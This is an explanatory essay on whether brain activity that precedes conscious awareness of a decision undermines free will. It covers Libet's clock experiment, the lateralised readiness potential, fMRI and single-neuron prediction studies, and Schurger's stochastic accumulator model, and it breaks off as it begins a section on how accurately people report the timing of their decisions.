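# Free will and unconscious brain activity before action: does late awareness of a decision undermine agency?

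## What did Libet measure, and why did it seem to threaten free will?

Most philosophers use "free will" to mean the control over one's own actions that a person needs to deserve praise or blame for them. Ancient philosophers worried that a chain of causes reaching back before anyone's birth might rule out such control, and medieval philosophers worried that God's foreknowledge might. In the 1980s, physiological experiments raised a new worry. When people make a simple movement at a moment of their own choosing, the brain's electrical activity starts to change before they move, and also before the moment at which they say they decided. If the brain is already preparing the movement before the person is aware of any decision, it is hard to see what the conscious decision adds.

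In 1983, Benjamin Libet, a physiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, and three colleagues published the measurement that set off the dispute. Scientists, philosophers and newspaper columnists have since drawn very large conclusions from it, some going as far as to claim that nobody ever acts freely. The data are modest by comparison. They consist of a few dozen averaged recordings from five students who watched a dot go round a screen.

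### A signal that comes before movement

Half of Libet's method was almost twenty years old. In the spring of 1964, Hans Helmut Kornhuber, chief physician at a neurological clinic in Freiburg, had lunch in a restaurant garden with his doctoral student Lüder Deecke. In *Readiness for Movement*, Kornhuber and Deecke (1989) recalled complaining there that brain research everywhere was "passive". They wanted to study what the brain does when a person starts an action unprompted.

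Brain activity before a voluntary movement was hard to measure for two reasons. Nobody can know beforehand when a person will choose to move, so there is no obvious moment to start looking. The signal is also tiny, about 10 to 15 millionths of a volt, so the brain's ordinary rhythms obscure it. Kornhuber and Deecke recorded the scalp signal and the muscle's activity together on magnetic tape, found the points at which the muscle fired, and analysed the tape backwards from there. Their machine could not play in reverse, so they turned the tape over. They then averaged the signal over more than a hundred movements, which cancelled out random fluctuations unrelated to the movement and left any activity that occurred at a consistent time before it.

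A slow negative drift in the scalp signal remained, on both sides of the head, beginning as much as one to two seconds before the person moved. They named it the *Bereitschaftspotential*, or readiness potential (RP).

*Do We Have Free Will?* (Libet, 1999) describes what Libet called the traditional view, in which conscious will commands the brain and so should appear before the RP or at its onset. But the RP starts half a second or more before the movement, and Libet thought it unlikely that people consciously will a flick of the wrist that far ahead. Resolving this required measuring when the conscious wish to move appears. Libet at first thought this was impossible, then had the idea of using a very fast clock.

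### The task and the clock

For *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) recruited six right-handed college students. One student's scalp signal was so poor that the results come from only the other five. Each student attended one or two training sessions and then six to eight half-day sessions, usually a week apart.

The student lay back in a lounge chair about two metres from a small round screen, with electrodes on the scalp and right forearm. A tone signalled the student to relax and look at the centre of the screen. One to three seconds later, a spot of light began to travel round the edge like the second hand of a clock, but it completed each revolution in 2.56 seconds. The rim was marked with the usual sixty divisions, so each "second" on this dial lasted about 43 milliseconds (ms). The student let the spot complete one revolution and then, whenever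 he or she felt like it, sharply flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand. In most sessions the experimenters also told the student to let the urge appear "at any time without any preplanning or concentration on when to act".

A few seconds after moving, the student reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. This reported moment is the W time. The forearm electrodes detected a burst of electrical activity in the muscle, and the start of this burst was used as the zero point for timing the movement. The burst also triggered the computer to save the scalp recording from just before it. If the student did not move, the computer saved nothing.

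Each series had forty such trials. The computer averaged the forty scalp recordings into one RP, and the experimenters averaged the forty W times into one mean. Libet's central comparison is therefore between two averages, not between the RP and the report from any single trial.

In half the sessions, the students read the remembered position off the dial. In the other half, the spot jumped to a stopping position chosen by the computer, and the student judged whether the awareness had come at an earlier position, a later one, or the same one. The stopping positions were 15 ms apart across a range of 600 ms, and the mean W time can be calculated by counting the answers. In one series, the range ended 200 ms after the movement, and the student answered "awareness first" 19 times and "together" 8 times. Counting each "together" as half, the mean is 200 − 15 × (19 + 4) = −145 ms, or 145 ms before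 the muscle fired. (A half-step correction and an allowance for one missing answer cancel out.) The two methods gave similar W times.

Two other kinds of series served as checks. In one, the students made the same movements but reported when they were aware of actually moving. In the other, they stayed still while the experimenter delivered a weak electrical pulse to the back of the right hand at an unpredictable time, and they reported where the spot had been when they felt the pulse. The experimenters knew when each pulse was delivered, so they could measure the students' error in matching an event to the position of a moving spot. On average, the students placed the pulse about 50 ms too early.

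### The times

The averages across all series, in milliseconds relative to the start of muscle activity, come out like this:

| Event | Average time |
|---|---|
| RP onset, in series where the student reported some planning | −1,025 |
| RP onset, in most series where every movement felt spontaneous | −535 |
| W: first awareness of wanting to move | −204 |
| Awareness of actually moving | −86 |
| Muscle activity begins | 0 |

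Later writers round the spontaneous RP to −550 ms and W to −200 ms. For about 350 ms, then, the brain signal has begun but the person is not yet aware of wanting to move. If the students placed their urges 50 ms too early, as they did with the pulses, then W moves to about −150 ms and the gap grows to about 400 ms.

The average RP began before the average W in every series, and in 26 of the 36 series none of the forty individual W reports fell before the onset of the averaged RP. In five series of spontaneous movements, however, the main part of the RP began only about 270 ms before the muscle became active, and less than 100 ms before W. Oddly, people placed the start of their movement slightly before the muscle became active. Libet and colleagues suggested that this awareness of moving comes from the brain's outgoing command, not from sensations in the hand.

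The first row of the table, with the earlier onset, covers series in which students said they had loosely planned, before some of the forty movements, to move within the next second or so. The RP began about half a second sooner in those series than in the spontaneous ones. Libet and colleagues attributed the extra half-second to a general preparation to act, and the shift at about −550 ms in the spontaneous series to the process that starts a particular movement. Planning made little difference to the W time, which averaged −233 ms in the series with some planning and −192 ms in the comparable series without. The students could tell a vague plan to move soon from the wish to move *now*, and they timed the wish.

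### Urges, intentions and decisions

The experimenters told the students to time the experience of "wanting" to move, and also described this experience as an urge, an intention or a decision. The students mostly settled on "wanting" or "urge". These words overlap in ordinary speech, but much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them.

An urge is a felt inclination to act, whereas a person who intends to act has settled on doing so. Someone on a diet can have a strong urge to take a second slice of cake without intending to take it. In *Free Will and Science*, a 2011 handbook chapter, the philosopher Alfred Mele classifies intentions by when the person plans to act. Al has a proximal intention if he decides to phone Bob now, and a distal one if he decides to phone Beth tomorrow evening. The action in a distal intention may be seconds or years away.

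Mele treats deciding as the momentary act of forming an intention, and many intentions arise without a decision. For example, Al intends to unlock his office door in the morning without deciding to, because he does it every day. He would have a decision to make if he heard a fight inside.

The students already had distal intentions when they arrived in the laboratory, since they had agreed to flex a hand many times over the next few hours. W concerns something much closer to the movement, either an urge or a proximal intention to flex now. When Mele was a subject in an experiment of this type, he planned to wait for an urge and then flex in response to it, but no urges came. So he silently said "now!" to himself, flexed at once, and reported where the dot had been when he said it. He thought of these silent commands as expressing conscious decisions. Another subject might just as honestly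 have reported an urge that came on its own.

### Who has something to lose

Philosophers disagree about what free will requires, which affects how worrying they find Libet's result.

Compatibilism is the view that people can have free will even if earlier events determine everything they do. For a compatibilist, the woman may act freely although her upbringing and the state of her brain made it certain that she would return the wallet. On this view, her freedom depends on conditions such as whether anybody forced her and whether she would have acted differently given a good reason to.

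Libertarianism (unrelated to the political philosophy) is the view that free will exists and requires indeterminism. For a libertarian, the woman is free only if her past and the laws of nature left it possible, at the moment of choice, for her to keep the money.

Free-will scepticism is the view that nobody has the control that free will requires. A sceptic can be glad that someone returned a wallet, and see the use of thanking them, while denying that they deserve credit in any deeper sense.

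Libet had libertarian sympathies, and argued in the 1999 essay that a free will not determined by natural law is at least as good a scientific option as its denial. But the challenge that people drew from the experiment has little to do with determinism. As the philosopher Markus Schlosser explains in *Free Will and the Unconscious Precursors of Choice*, a compatibilist can easily accept that a conscious intention has causes in the brain. The challenge comes from an unconscious process that is already *specific* to the coming movement before the person is aware of intending it. The challenge is the same whether that process is fully determined or partly random, so a compatibilist who thinks that free actions begin with a conscious decision has as much to explain as a libertarian who thinks so.

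### The argument in five premises

An electrical trace does not refute free will unaided. Mele (2013), in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, lays out the reasoning that people use to get from one to the other. The actions in these experiments do not have conscious decisions or intentions among their causes; so probably no bodily actions do; an action is free only if it has such a cause; so probably no bodily actions are free. Mele's opening step already packs several claims together. If one unpacks it, and adds an assumption that usually goes unspoken, the argument has five premises:

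1. The early brain activity is the decision to move, or settles that the person will move.
2. The time at which people report becoming aware of the decision is accurate.
3. What holds of wrist movements in the laboratory holds of decisions in general.
4. Free will requires conscious initiation: a person acts freely only by starting the action through consciously forming the intention to do it.
5. Awareness that does not initiate an action gives the person no control over it.

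If the early brain activity settles that a movement will happen 550 ms before it does, and people become aware of their intention to move only about 200 ms before, then the students did not consciously initiate their movements. If wrist movements are typical of actions in general, then nobody consciously initiates any action, and if free will requires conscious initiation, nobody has free will.

That chain uses only the first four premises. The fifth is for anyone who doubts the fourth. They could agree that consciousness comes too late to start an action but think it still does something valuable, by stopping the action, steering it, or changing what the person does next time. Premise 5 rules out that reply. In its strongest form, it becomes epiphenomenalism about conscious intention, the view that conscious intentions accompany actions but never cause them.

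### Which parts were Libet's

Libet believed in free will, although he is often described as the man who disproved it. He held some of the five premises firmly and others with reservations, and he did not accept the last.

Libet held a hedged version of Premise 1. In 1983 he and his colleagues wrote that the brain "'decides' to initiate or, at the least, prepare to initiate the act" before the person is aware of it. Schlosser points to the quotation marks around "decides" and doubts that Libet meant a literal decision. On Schlosser's reading, the early activity belongs to a process that will end in the movement unless the person calls it off, and this is enough to raise the problem whether or not the process counts as a decision. Libet and his colleagues also considered and rejected a rival idea in the 1983 paper. Brain activity might vary at random until it crosses some threshold, and the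 real decision might be the crossing, which could happen at about the W time. They answered that something would still have to bias the random variation from the onset of the RP onwards, so the brain would still begin the act unconsciously.

Libet also accepted premise 2 and worked hard to support it, using both the pulses to the hand and the two ways of reporting to back up the W times. But he and his colleagues conceded that no independent measurement could check when an urge arose, in the way that the known time of a pulse checks a report of feeling it.

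Libet changed his position on premise 3. The 1983 paper ends by limiting the finding to spontaneous, quickly performed acts; where people first deliberate about whether to act or what to do, "the possibilities for conscious initiation and control would not be excluded". By 1999 Libet was prepared to generalise. He argued that scientists often study a simple system and find that the result holds widely, as with the charge on the electron, which Robert Millikan measured in one set-up and which is the same everywhere. Libet also relied on the series with planning. Since W stayed near −200 ms even when students had planned ahead, he thought that the last step, the intention to act *now*, might follow the same sequence in every voluntary act, however long the deliberation before it. Schlosser finds a related thought in Libet's writing of 1985: every decision, trivial or important, must eventually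 engage the brain mechanisms that start movements. If people are not free at that last stage, it is hard to see how they could be free at all.

Libet is easiest to misread on premise 4. In *Unconscious cerebral initiative and the role of conscious will in voluntary action*, Libet (1985) set a condition for conscious initiation, which Schlosser quotes. A conscious intention could initiate a movement only if it came before, or at the same time as, the onset of the brain processes specific to that movement. The students' intentions did not meet this condition. But Libet concluded that the traditional idea of free will needed revising, not that free will was gone. He moved it to a later point in the process, as a power to veto, or stop, an action after its preparation has begun.

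The psychologist Max Velmans had proposed that a choice which begins unconsciously could still be free and the person's own, but Libet rejected this. Nobody holds people responsible for what they do during an epileptic seizure, because they have no conscious control over it, and Libet saw no reason to treat an unconsciously developed choice in a healthy person differently. He therefore required that a person consciously control whether a free action happens, even if the action doesn't start consciously.

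Premise 5 came from others. As Mele recounts, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and the neurologist Mark Hallett accepted Libet's account of when decisions occur and dismissed the remaining window for free will as an illusion. In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), Wegner argued more generally that the experience of willing an action is a poor guide to what causes it. In 2008, the psychologists Henry Roediger, Michael Goode and Franklin Zaromb wrote that "clearly conscious intention cannot cause an action" if a neural event that correlates with the action comes before the intention.

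Mele collects public statements that went further. A 2008 news item about a brain-scanning study in the same tradition was headlined "Case Closed for Free Will". The biologist Jerry Coyne told newspaper readers in 2012 that neuroscience supports the idea that free will is "a complete illusion". The writer Sam Harris called free will a non-starter in 2011, but his reason was that no account of mental and physical causation leaves room for it. That objection is older, and it would be just as strong or weak if Libet's students had reported their urges before the readiness potential began.

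## Do the brain signals before an action show that the decision has already been made?

The strong version of Premise 1 is that the early brain activity is the decision to move. The weak version is that this activity, whether or not it counts as a decision, already settles that the person will move. Libet's recordings support neither version very well. The early RP appears on both sides of the head, so it does not show which hand is about to move. Libet's computer also kept only the recordings that ended in a movement, so nobody could check how often the same activity occurred without one. Later experimenters looked for more informative signals.

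### A signal for one hand

*Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* (Armstrong, Sale and Cunnington, 2018) divides the readiness potential (RP) into two parts. The early part starts one to two seconds before the movement and comes from regions involved in planning movements of any kind. The late part starts about 400 ms before the movement, when the slope steepens and the signal becomes stronger over the side of the brain that controls the moving hand. Subtracting the signal on one side from the signal on the other gives the lateralised readiness potential (LRP), which shows when the brain has begun to prepare one hand more than the other.

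In 1999 the psychologists Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer used the LRP to find out which brain event goes with awareness. Eight right-handed people watched a Libet-style clock and pressed a key with their left or right index finger. In some blocks the hand was fixed beforehand, and in others they chose a hand on every trial. Afterwards they reported when they had first begun to prepare the movement.

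Haggard and Eimer tested whether brain signals could cause awareness of a decision. They weren't predicting choices, so they had no accuracy score to compare with chance. They relied on John Stuart Mill's rule that if one thing causes another, the second should vary when the first does. They split each person's trials into a half with earlier W times and a half with later ones. If the RP caused the awareness, it should have started earlier in the early half, but it did not. The LRP did start earlier in that half, at 906 ms before the key press compared with 713 ms in the late half. The average W times were 530 and 179 ms before the key press.

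On these numbers, brain activity favours one hand some 400 to 500 ms before the person is aware of preparing to move it. That would be better evidence for premise 1 than the RP, because the LRP concerns a particular movement. But the size of the gap depends heavily on how one dates the start of a gradual curve. Haggard and Eimer fitted lines to the curve, which tends to give early dates. When they instead dated the onset from the point where the signal rose clearly above the background noise, it came 377 ms later on average. With that correction, the LRP starts at about −529 ms on the early trials, where W was −530 ms, and at about −336 ms on the late trials, where W was −179 ms. The lead therefore disappears on the early trials and shrinks to about 160 ms on the late ones.

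The link between the LRP and awareness was also fragile. Two of the eight participants produced most of the effect, and without either of them it would not have reached statistical significance. Other researchers repeated the analysis with a larger group and found that a person's LRP did not start earlier on trials with earlier awareness.

### Predicting left or right from a brain scan

The gaps in these experiments are fractions of a second, so a modest error in the times people report could account for much of them. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reported a gap of several seconds, which is too long for such an error to explain.

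The experimenters used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity by a few seconds. Participants lay in the scanner watching letters that changed twice a second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger, then picked out the letter that had been on the screen when they made their decision. The experimenters tested 36 people beforehand, scanned 14 who pressed left and right about equally often without being told to, and analysed the data from 12. On average the press came almost 22 seconds into a trial, which left a long stretch of earlier brain activity to search.

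The experimenters then trained a pattern classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to distinguish the activity before left presses from the activity before right ones. Activity in two regions predicted the choice seven seconds before the decision: the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and an area around the precuneus, on the inner surface towards the back. Because the blood signal lags behind neural activity, Soon and colleagues put the lead at up to ten seconds. The predictions were around 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. In a follow-up with a stronger scanner, *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011), Bode and colleagues reached at most 57% accuracy, and their earliest successful prediction came about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision.

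*Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* (Allefeld, Soon and colleagues, 2013) points out that the classifier worked on patterns estimated over a whole scanning run, not on single presses. The result therefore doesn't quite show that a machine can predict which button you will press ten seconds before you do. Even 60% accuracy on single presses would have been a weak forecast, removing about 0.03 of the one bit of uncertainty in a fair choice between two buttons.

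Allefeld and colleagues also found that a rule based only on the previous button press predicted the next one with 64% accuracy in the 2008 data. People trying to behave randomly tend to switch too often, and these participants changed buttons about 65% of the time. The rule's accuracy cannot be compared directly with the scanner's, because the rule was tested on individual presses and the scanner's figure comes from averaged scans. Still, the rule's success raises the possibility that the scanner picked up a lingering trace of the previous choice, which helped predict the next one because participants tended to alternate.

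The original experimenters had anticipated the objection that the signal was left over from the previous trial. It appeared about 12 seconds after that trial ended and at first grew stronger over time, whereas a leftover trace should fade. They also argued that the sequences of presses looked random, but that defence is less convincing after the 2013 analysis. In *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, the original group (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, 2014) reached the conclusion stated in the title. So simple carry-over probably does not explain the result. Remembering the last press could still influence the next one, but the early activity would then be a reason the person leans towards one button rather than a decision to press it.

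A low score has two possible explanations, and the experiment can't fully separate them. The brain may have already settled on a button but the scanner read the signal poorly, or there may have been only a slight bias, which the scanner read fairly well and the person could easily have gone against. Soon and colleagues' classifier did better with the motor cortex once participants were pressing the button, so the method can read a committed choice more clearly than it read the earlier activity. But different regions may encode choices in patterns of different coarseness, so the comparison is only suggestive.

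Soon and colleagues thought that the frontopolar cortex might be where the decision was first made, with the precuneus storing it until it reached awareness. They were more cautious in a press release carried by the German science news service idw in 2008, saying that "we do not know yet where the final decision is made", or whether a person can still reverse a choice that these regions have prepared.

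### Single neurons

Surgeons sometimes implant fine electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where the seizures start. In *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex Predicts Volition*, Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) asked twelve such patients to do Libet's task on a laptop, pressing a key instead of flexing the wrist. The patients' W times averaged 193 ms before the press, close to Libet's figure.

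The electrodes recorded 1,019 units, each a single neuron or a small cluster. Of the 760 units in the medial frontal lobe, on the inner surface of the front of the brain, 128 (17%) fired at a different rate in the last 400 ms before W than one to two seconds earlier. In the temporal lobe, which is less involved in starting movements, only 8% did. Some neurons fired faster as W approached, and others fired more slowly. The changes were most common in the supplementary motor area (SMA), a region that helps prepare movements. In a few neurons, they began several seconds before W.

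Fried and colleagues then trained a classifier to distinguish activity shortly before W from baseline activity earlier in the same trials. With 37 neurons recorded together in one session from one patient, the classifier was 73% accurate at 500 ms before W. When the researchers pooled 512 units from different patients as if they belonged to a single brain, accuracy at the same point rose to almost 90%.

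| Experiment | What the classifier told apart | Time before reported decision | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and colleagues | Coming left press from coming right press | 7 s, perhaps 10 s | About 60% |
| Fried and colleagues, 37 neurons, one patient | Coming decision from earlier baseline | 0.5 s | 73% |
| Fried and colleagues, 512 pooled units | Coming decision from earlier baseline | 0.5 s | Nearly 90% |
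| Fried and colleagues, 512 pooled units | Coming decision from earlier baseline | 1 s | Over 70% |

The entries in the last column aren't directly comparable because the studies predicted different things. Soon and colleagues tried to predict *which* button a person would press. Most of Fried's patients had only one action to perform, and the classifier detected when they were close to performing it. Three other patients chose which hand to use, and their neural activity predicted the choice well above chance, but that result came from only 83 units.

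Fried and colleagues also tried to predict W. Their program found a W in 98% of trials, on average 152 ms before the time the patient gave, with a standard deviation of 370 ms. They suggested that the feeling of will arises when the combined firing of these neurons crosses a threshold. Fried defended this general picture in a later review, *Neurons as will and representation*, which traces the experience of voluntary action to earlier activity in the frontal and parietal lobes.

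### What a successful forecast shows

Brain activity can predict a decision that has not yet been made, because the activity may contribute to the decision or share a cause with it. Suppose your friend can predict with 95% accuracy that you will order coffee after lunch. This does not show that you had already decided on coffee before you sat down. Your friend knows your tastes, which are among the causes of your decision. Above-chance prediction does show that the choice did not arise at the moment of awareness without earlier causes, which is a problem for anyone who believes that it did.

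Another problem with the high scores from single neurons is that they describe activity only in trials that ended with a movement. Premise 1 depends on how often the activity is followed by a movement, which can differ greatly from the share of movements that the activity precedes. If a pattern comes before nine out of ten movements, but also appears an average of three times per trial without a movement following, then ten trials contain 9 appearances followed by a movement and 30 that are not. A movement therefore follows only about 23% of the pattern's appearances.

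Some engineers have run into this problem while trying to build devices that monitor a person's brain signals continuously and act as soon as the person intends to move. The RP has been a rather poor trigger for such devices, possibly because the brain often drifts towards movement and then back.

### How random drift can look like a plan

That explanation comes from Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), who used it to reinterpret the RP in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*. Psychologists had long modelled decisions about what a person sees, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right, as a running total of evidence that triggers a response when it reaches a threshold. Participants in Libet's task have no evidence to add up, because they have no reason to move at one moment rather than another. Schurger and colleagues proposed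 that the brain uses the same mechanism anyway, and that random fluctuations largely determine when the total reaches the threshold.

Their stochastic accumulator model updates the total in tiny steps:

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

The symbols have the following meanings, with the values that Schurger and colleagues used:

- x is the current level of activity, which starts each trial at 0, and Δx is its change in one step.
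- Δt is the length of a step, 0.001 seconds.
- I is a constant push towards moving (0.11). The participant has agreed to move before too long, and I represents the pressure to get on with it.
- k is the leak (0.5), which drains away a fixed proportion of x per unit of time.
- ξ is a random number, drawn afresh at each step from a bell curve centred on zero.
- c sets the size of the random fluctuations (0.1).

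When x reaches a threshold, β = 0.298, the model produces a movement.

Without the noise, x would rise until the push and the leak balanced, at I/k = 0.22, and stay there, below the threshold. The noise makes x fluctuate around that level with a standard deviation of c/√(2k) = 0.1. The threshold is less than one standard deviation above that level, so x will eventually cross it.

This would produce a smooth build-up that starts a second or more before the movement because Kornhuber and Deecke averaged backwards from the movement. A coin can illustrate the effect. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly, scoring +1 for heads and −1 for tails, the total for the latest four tosses wanders between −4 and +4 and averages zero. We can then say that a "movement" happens whenever the total is +4, and look back from all those moments.

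At the movement, the last four tosses were all heads. One toss earlier, the score included three of those heads plus one older toss, which was as likely to be tails as heads and so contributes zero on average. The average score was therefore 3. Two tosses earlier it was 2, and so on:

| Tosses before the "movement" | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

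The average rises steadily from four tosses before the movement, even though nothing started preparing the movement at that point. Three tosses before the movement, only the first of the four heads had come up, and the chance that the next three tosses would also be heads was only one in eight. Individual runs need not resemble the average. If the eight tosses ending in the movement were three heads, a tail and four heads, the score would stay at 2 for four tosses and then jump to 4.

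The model is more complicated than the coin example because each trial ends when x first crosses the threshold and x gradually leaks away, but the same principle applies. Successive values of x depend on one another, so if x is high now, it was usually fairly high a moment ago. If researchers select only the moments when x is high enough to cause a movement and average the values leading up to them, the average shows a slow rise.

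Schurger and colleagues chose the values of the model's parameters I, k and β to match how long 16 participants waited before pressing a button in Libet's task. With the same values, the model reproduced the shape of the readiness potential up to 150 ms before the press, accounting for 96% of the variation in the averaged curve.

On this account, the decision to move *now* is the crossing of the threshold, about 150 ms before the button press. Participants reported their urges an average of 152 ms before the press, so there would be no long interval in which the brain had decided but the person didn't yet know. Libet and his colleagues had rejected a similar idea in 1983, arguing that something must bias the fluctuations from the onset of the RP. In the model, the bias is I, which is present from the start of the trial, and nothing special happens at the onset.

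The model weakens the evidence for premise 1, but it does not show that a *conscious* decision causes the movement. Schurger and colleagues distinguish the threshold crossing from the feeling of deciding, and leave open whether that feeling has any effects.

### The interruption test

If the fluctuations go on all the time, they should be detectable even when the person is not about to move. Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task with one change, in a version they called *Libetus interruptus*. At unpredictable moments, participants heard a click and had to press the button as fast as they could. If activity happened to be near the threshold when the click came, the response should be quick. The quickest responses should therefore follow a drift in the scalp signal that began before the click, even though nobody could anticipate it.

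The experimenters compared the fastest third of responses with the slowest third in 13 participants. In the half-second before the click, the signal was more negative for fast responses than for slow ones, at the same electrodes that showed the RP. Participants said "coincidence" if a click came just as they were about to move anyway, and the experimenters dropped those trials, about 4% of the total. Fast responses were no more common late in a trial, which counts against the idea that people were simply getting readier as they waited.

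A defender of unconscious decisions could say that the brain had been preparing a movement at those moments without the participants knowing. Schurger and colleagues reply that this would have to happen several times in a trial, with all but one of the preparations ending without leading to a movement. Even if this activity counts as preparation, it doesn't settle that the person will move. Schurger and colleagues' results show that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous fluctuations, but they wrote that the experiment does not prove that it does.

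### How much of the work does the noise do?

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) say in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* that many later writers were less careful. John-Dylan Haynes led the 2008 scanning study, so he had some stake, but whether the criticisms are right depends on the mathematics.

The evidence for the fluctuations is indirect. Nobody has measured the model's x on a single trial and seen it fluctuate until it crossed a threshold. Schurger and colleagues fitted averaged curves, and Bogler and colleagues show that a very different model, the linear ballistic accumulator, produces similar curves. In this model, only the starting point and speed are random, and both are set at the beginning of each trial. The level then rises in a straight line until it reaches the threshold. This model produces realistic waiting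 times and a realistic RP. It also explains the interruption test, since a click gets a quick response if it comes when the level is already high.

The two models have opposite implications for the weak version of premise 1. If the level wanders, the time of movement remains open until shortly before it happens, but if the level rises in a straight line, that time is fixed at the start of the trial, seconds before the person is aware of any urge. Some animal evidence supports early influences of this kind. Bogler and colleagues cite evidence from rats that had to choose between a small immediate reward and a larger later one. The activity of some neurons in the rats' motor cortex predicted how long they would wait, mostly around the start of the trial or even before it. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also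 reports long lead times. But even the straight-line model gives no special role to the onset of the RP, where Libet located the unconscious decision. In that model, the time of movement depends on whatever sets the speed of the rise, which Bogler and colleagues suggest could be something like motivation or impulsivity, both ordinary causes of decisions.

The other main criticism concerns the constant push, I, which summaries of Schurger's model often leave out when they describe the movement as the product of noise alone. Bogler and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials and added up how much each term had contributed by the time the level crossed the threshold. On average, the push contributed 0.7, more than twice the threshold (the leak drains the surplus), and the noise contributed zero. More than half of the simulated movements happened within five seconds, while the average level was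 still rising, so the push does not generally raise the level to a plateau from which a chance fluctuation then carries it over the threshold. In a later version of the model, the push is strong enough to bring the level over the threshold without any noise.

Both descriptions of the model are right, because the noise dominates over milliseconds and the push dominates over seconds. In a single step of a thousandth of a second, the push adds 0.00011, while a typical random kick is about 0.003, nearly thirty times larger. But the push always acts in the same direction, while random kicks in opposite directions cancel, so over ten seconds the push adds up to 1.1 and the kicks typically to about 0.3 in one direction or the other. The push therefore explains why a person moves at all within a reasonable time, and the noise explains why the movement comes after six seconds on one trial and eleven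 on the next. The push is also the part of the model that most resembles the participant's own purpose, since it represents having agreed to the experimenter's request.

Newer modelling has made the fluctuation account more biologically plausible. Technology Networks' *How the Brain Initiates Spontaneous Actions* describes work by Jake Gavenas, Uri Maoz and Aaron Schurger, who simulated simple networks of neurons and compared them with recordings from inside human brains. In the simulations, neurons that each fluctuate rapidly can interact so that the group's overall activity rises and falls slowly without an outside signal. This answers one doubt about whether real neurons could produce drifts as slow as the RP, but it does not show that every RP arises this way.

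Some older evidence is also hard to explain by random drift alone. Armstrong and colleagues review experiments in which the RP was larger, and sometimes longer, before complicated movements than before simple ones. Drift unrelated to the coming movement would not be expected to produce this difference. Part of the RP may therefore reflect preparation, with random fluctuations affecting when the movement starts. The single-neuron recordings are consistent with this combination, since Fried and colleagues saw gradual changes on some individual trials and abrupt ones on others.

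### An urge, a decision, or neither?

Even if some of the early activity does prepare a particular movement, Mele argues that it need not be a decision. He suggests that the activity half a second before the movement may reflect an urge to flex soon, or something that tends to produce one, while the proximal intention forms later, around W. A person with an urge can still decide against acting on it, and Libet's method could not detect cases where this happened.

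Mele supports this with reaction times. In one experiment, people watched a Libet-style clock and pressed a button whenever they heard a tone, and their muscles became active 231 ms after the tone on average. That interval includes the time needed to hear the tone and form the intention to press, so an intention to press *now* must activate the muscles in less than 231 ms. If Libet's students had formed the same sort of intention at −550 ms, it would be odd for their muscles to take more than twice as long to become active. People waiting for a tone are already prepared to respond, but Libet's students had also practised a single movement and were waiting to make it, so the difference in readiness is probably too small to explain the longer delay.

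Schlosser thinks that calling the early activity an urge does not remove the threat, because the conscious intention still arrives after a process specific to the action has started. He applies this argument particularly to the 2008 scans, where the early activity was specific to one of the two buttons. Anyone who calls that activity only an urge has to explain what the conscious decision contributed beyond allowing the urge to lead to action. This is hard when the buttons are identical, since the person has no reason other than the urge to choose one over the other.

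I think Schlosser is right about the wording, but the factual question remains open. The threat to agency requires activity that is both specific to an action and strong enough to carry it through by default, and no single experiment has shown both well before awareness. The brain scans show activity specific to one press, but it predicts the choice too weakly to show that either press was the default. The pooled neurons give a much stronger signal, but mostly in a task with only one possible action, and without a count of false alarms. The LRP is specific to one hand, but its lead over awareness shrinks or vanishes when its onset is dated by a different method. A weak influence on which button someone presses is also nothing unusual. Thirst influences whether people reach for a glass of water, and it can begin to do so before they notice they are thirsty.

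Another way to resist Mele is to insist that the early activity is an unconscious intention. Ordinary life seems full of intentions that people don't notice having. An experienced driver, for example, intentionally signals before a turn while thinking about dinner. Some people find the idea of an unconscious intention contradictory, because they think of an intention as something a person can report and weigh against their other aims. Mele, however, accepts that intentions can be unconscious. On this view, a state is an intention because it settles what the person will do and then guides them in doing it.

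That makes unconscious intentions possible, but early brain activity counts as an intention only if it settles what the person will do. A fluctuation that usually fades away doesn't do this, and neither does a pattern in the frontopolar cortex that slightly favours the left button. Activity in roughly the last fifth of a second before the action is a much better candidate, and by then participants say they are aware of deciding.

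If better recordings one day revealed a state that occurred two seconds before awareness and did meet the standard, though, the strong version of Premise 1 would be true. It would also be natural to say that the *person* had decided, since the state would do exactly what the person's intentions do. This is close to Velmans's view, which Libet rejected, that a choice can begin unconsciously and still be one's own.

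## How accurately can people report when they decided?

Premise 2 is that people accurately report when they became aware of a decision. In Libet's averages, the RP begins about a third of a second before W, so an error of a few tenths of a second in W could account for most of that gap.

Doubts about this kind of measurement are older than Libet. Eighteenth-century astronomers timed stars by watching them cross a line in the telescope while listening to the beats of a clock. In 1796 David Kinnebrook, an assistant at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, lost his job because his times did not match those of his superior, Nevil Maskelyne. The Prussian astronomer Friedrich Bessel later showed that even well-trained observers each have their own bias in this task. Wilhelm Wundt adapted the method for psychology, using a pointer that moved round a dial, and Libet's clock descends from Wundt's.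 *Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) reviews what psychologists have learned about the errors of Libet's clock.

### Reading an inner event off a dial

The students in Libet's experiment had to notice an inner event, see where a fast-moving spot was at that moment, and remember the position for a few seconds.

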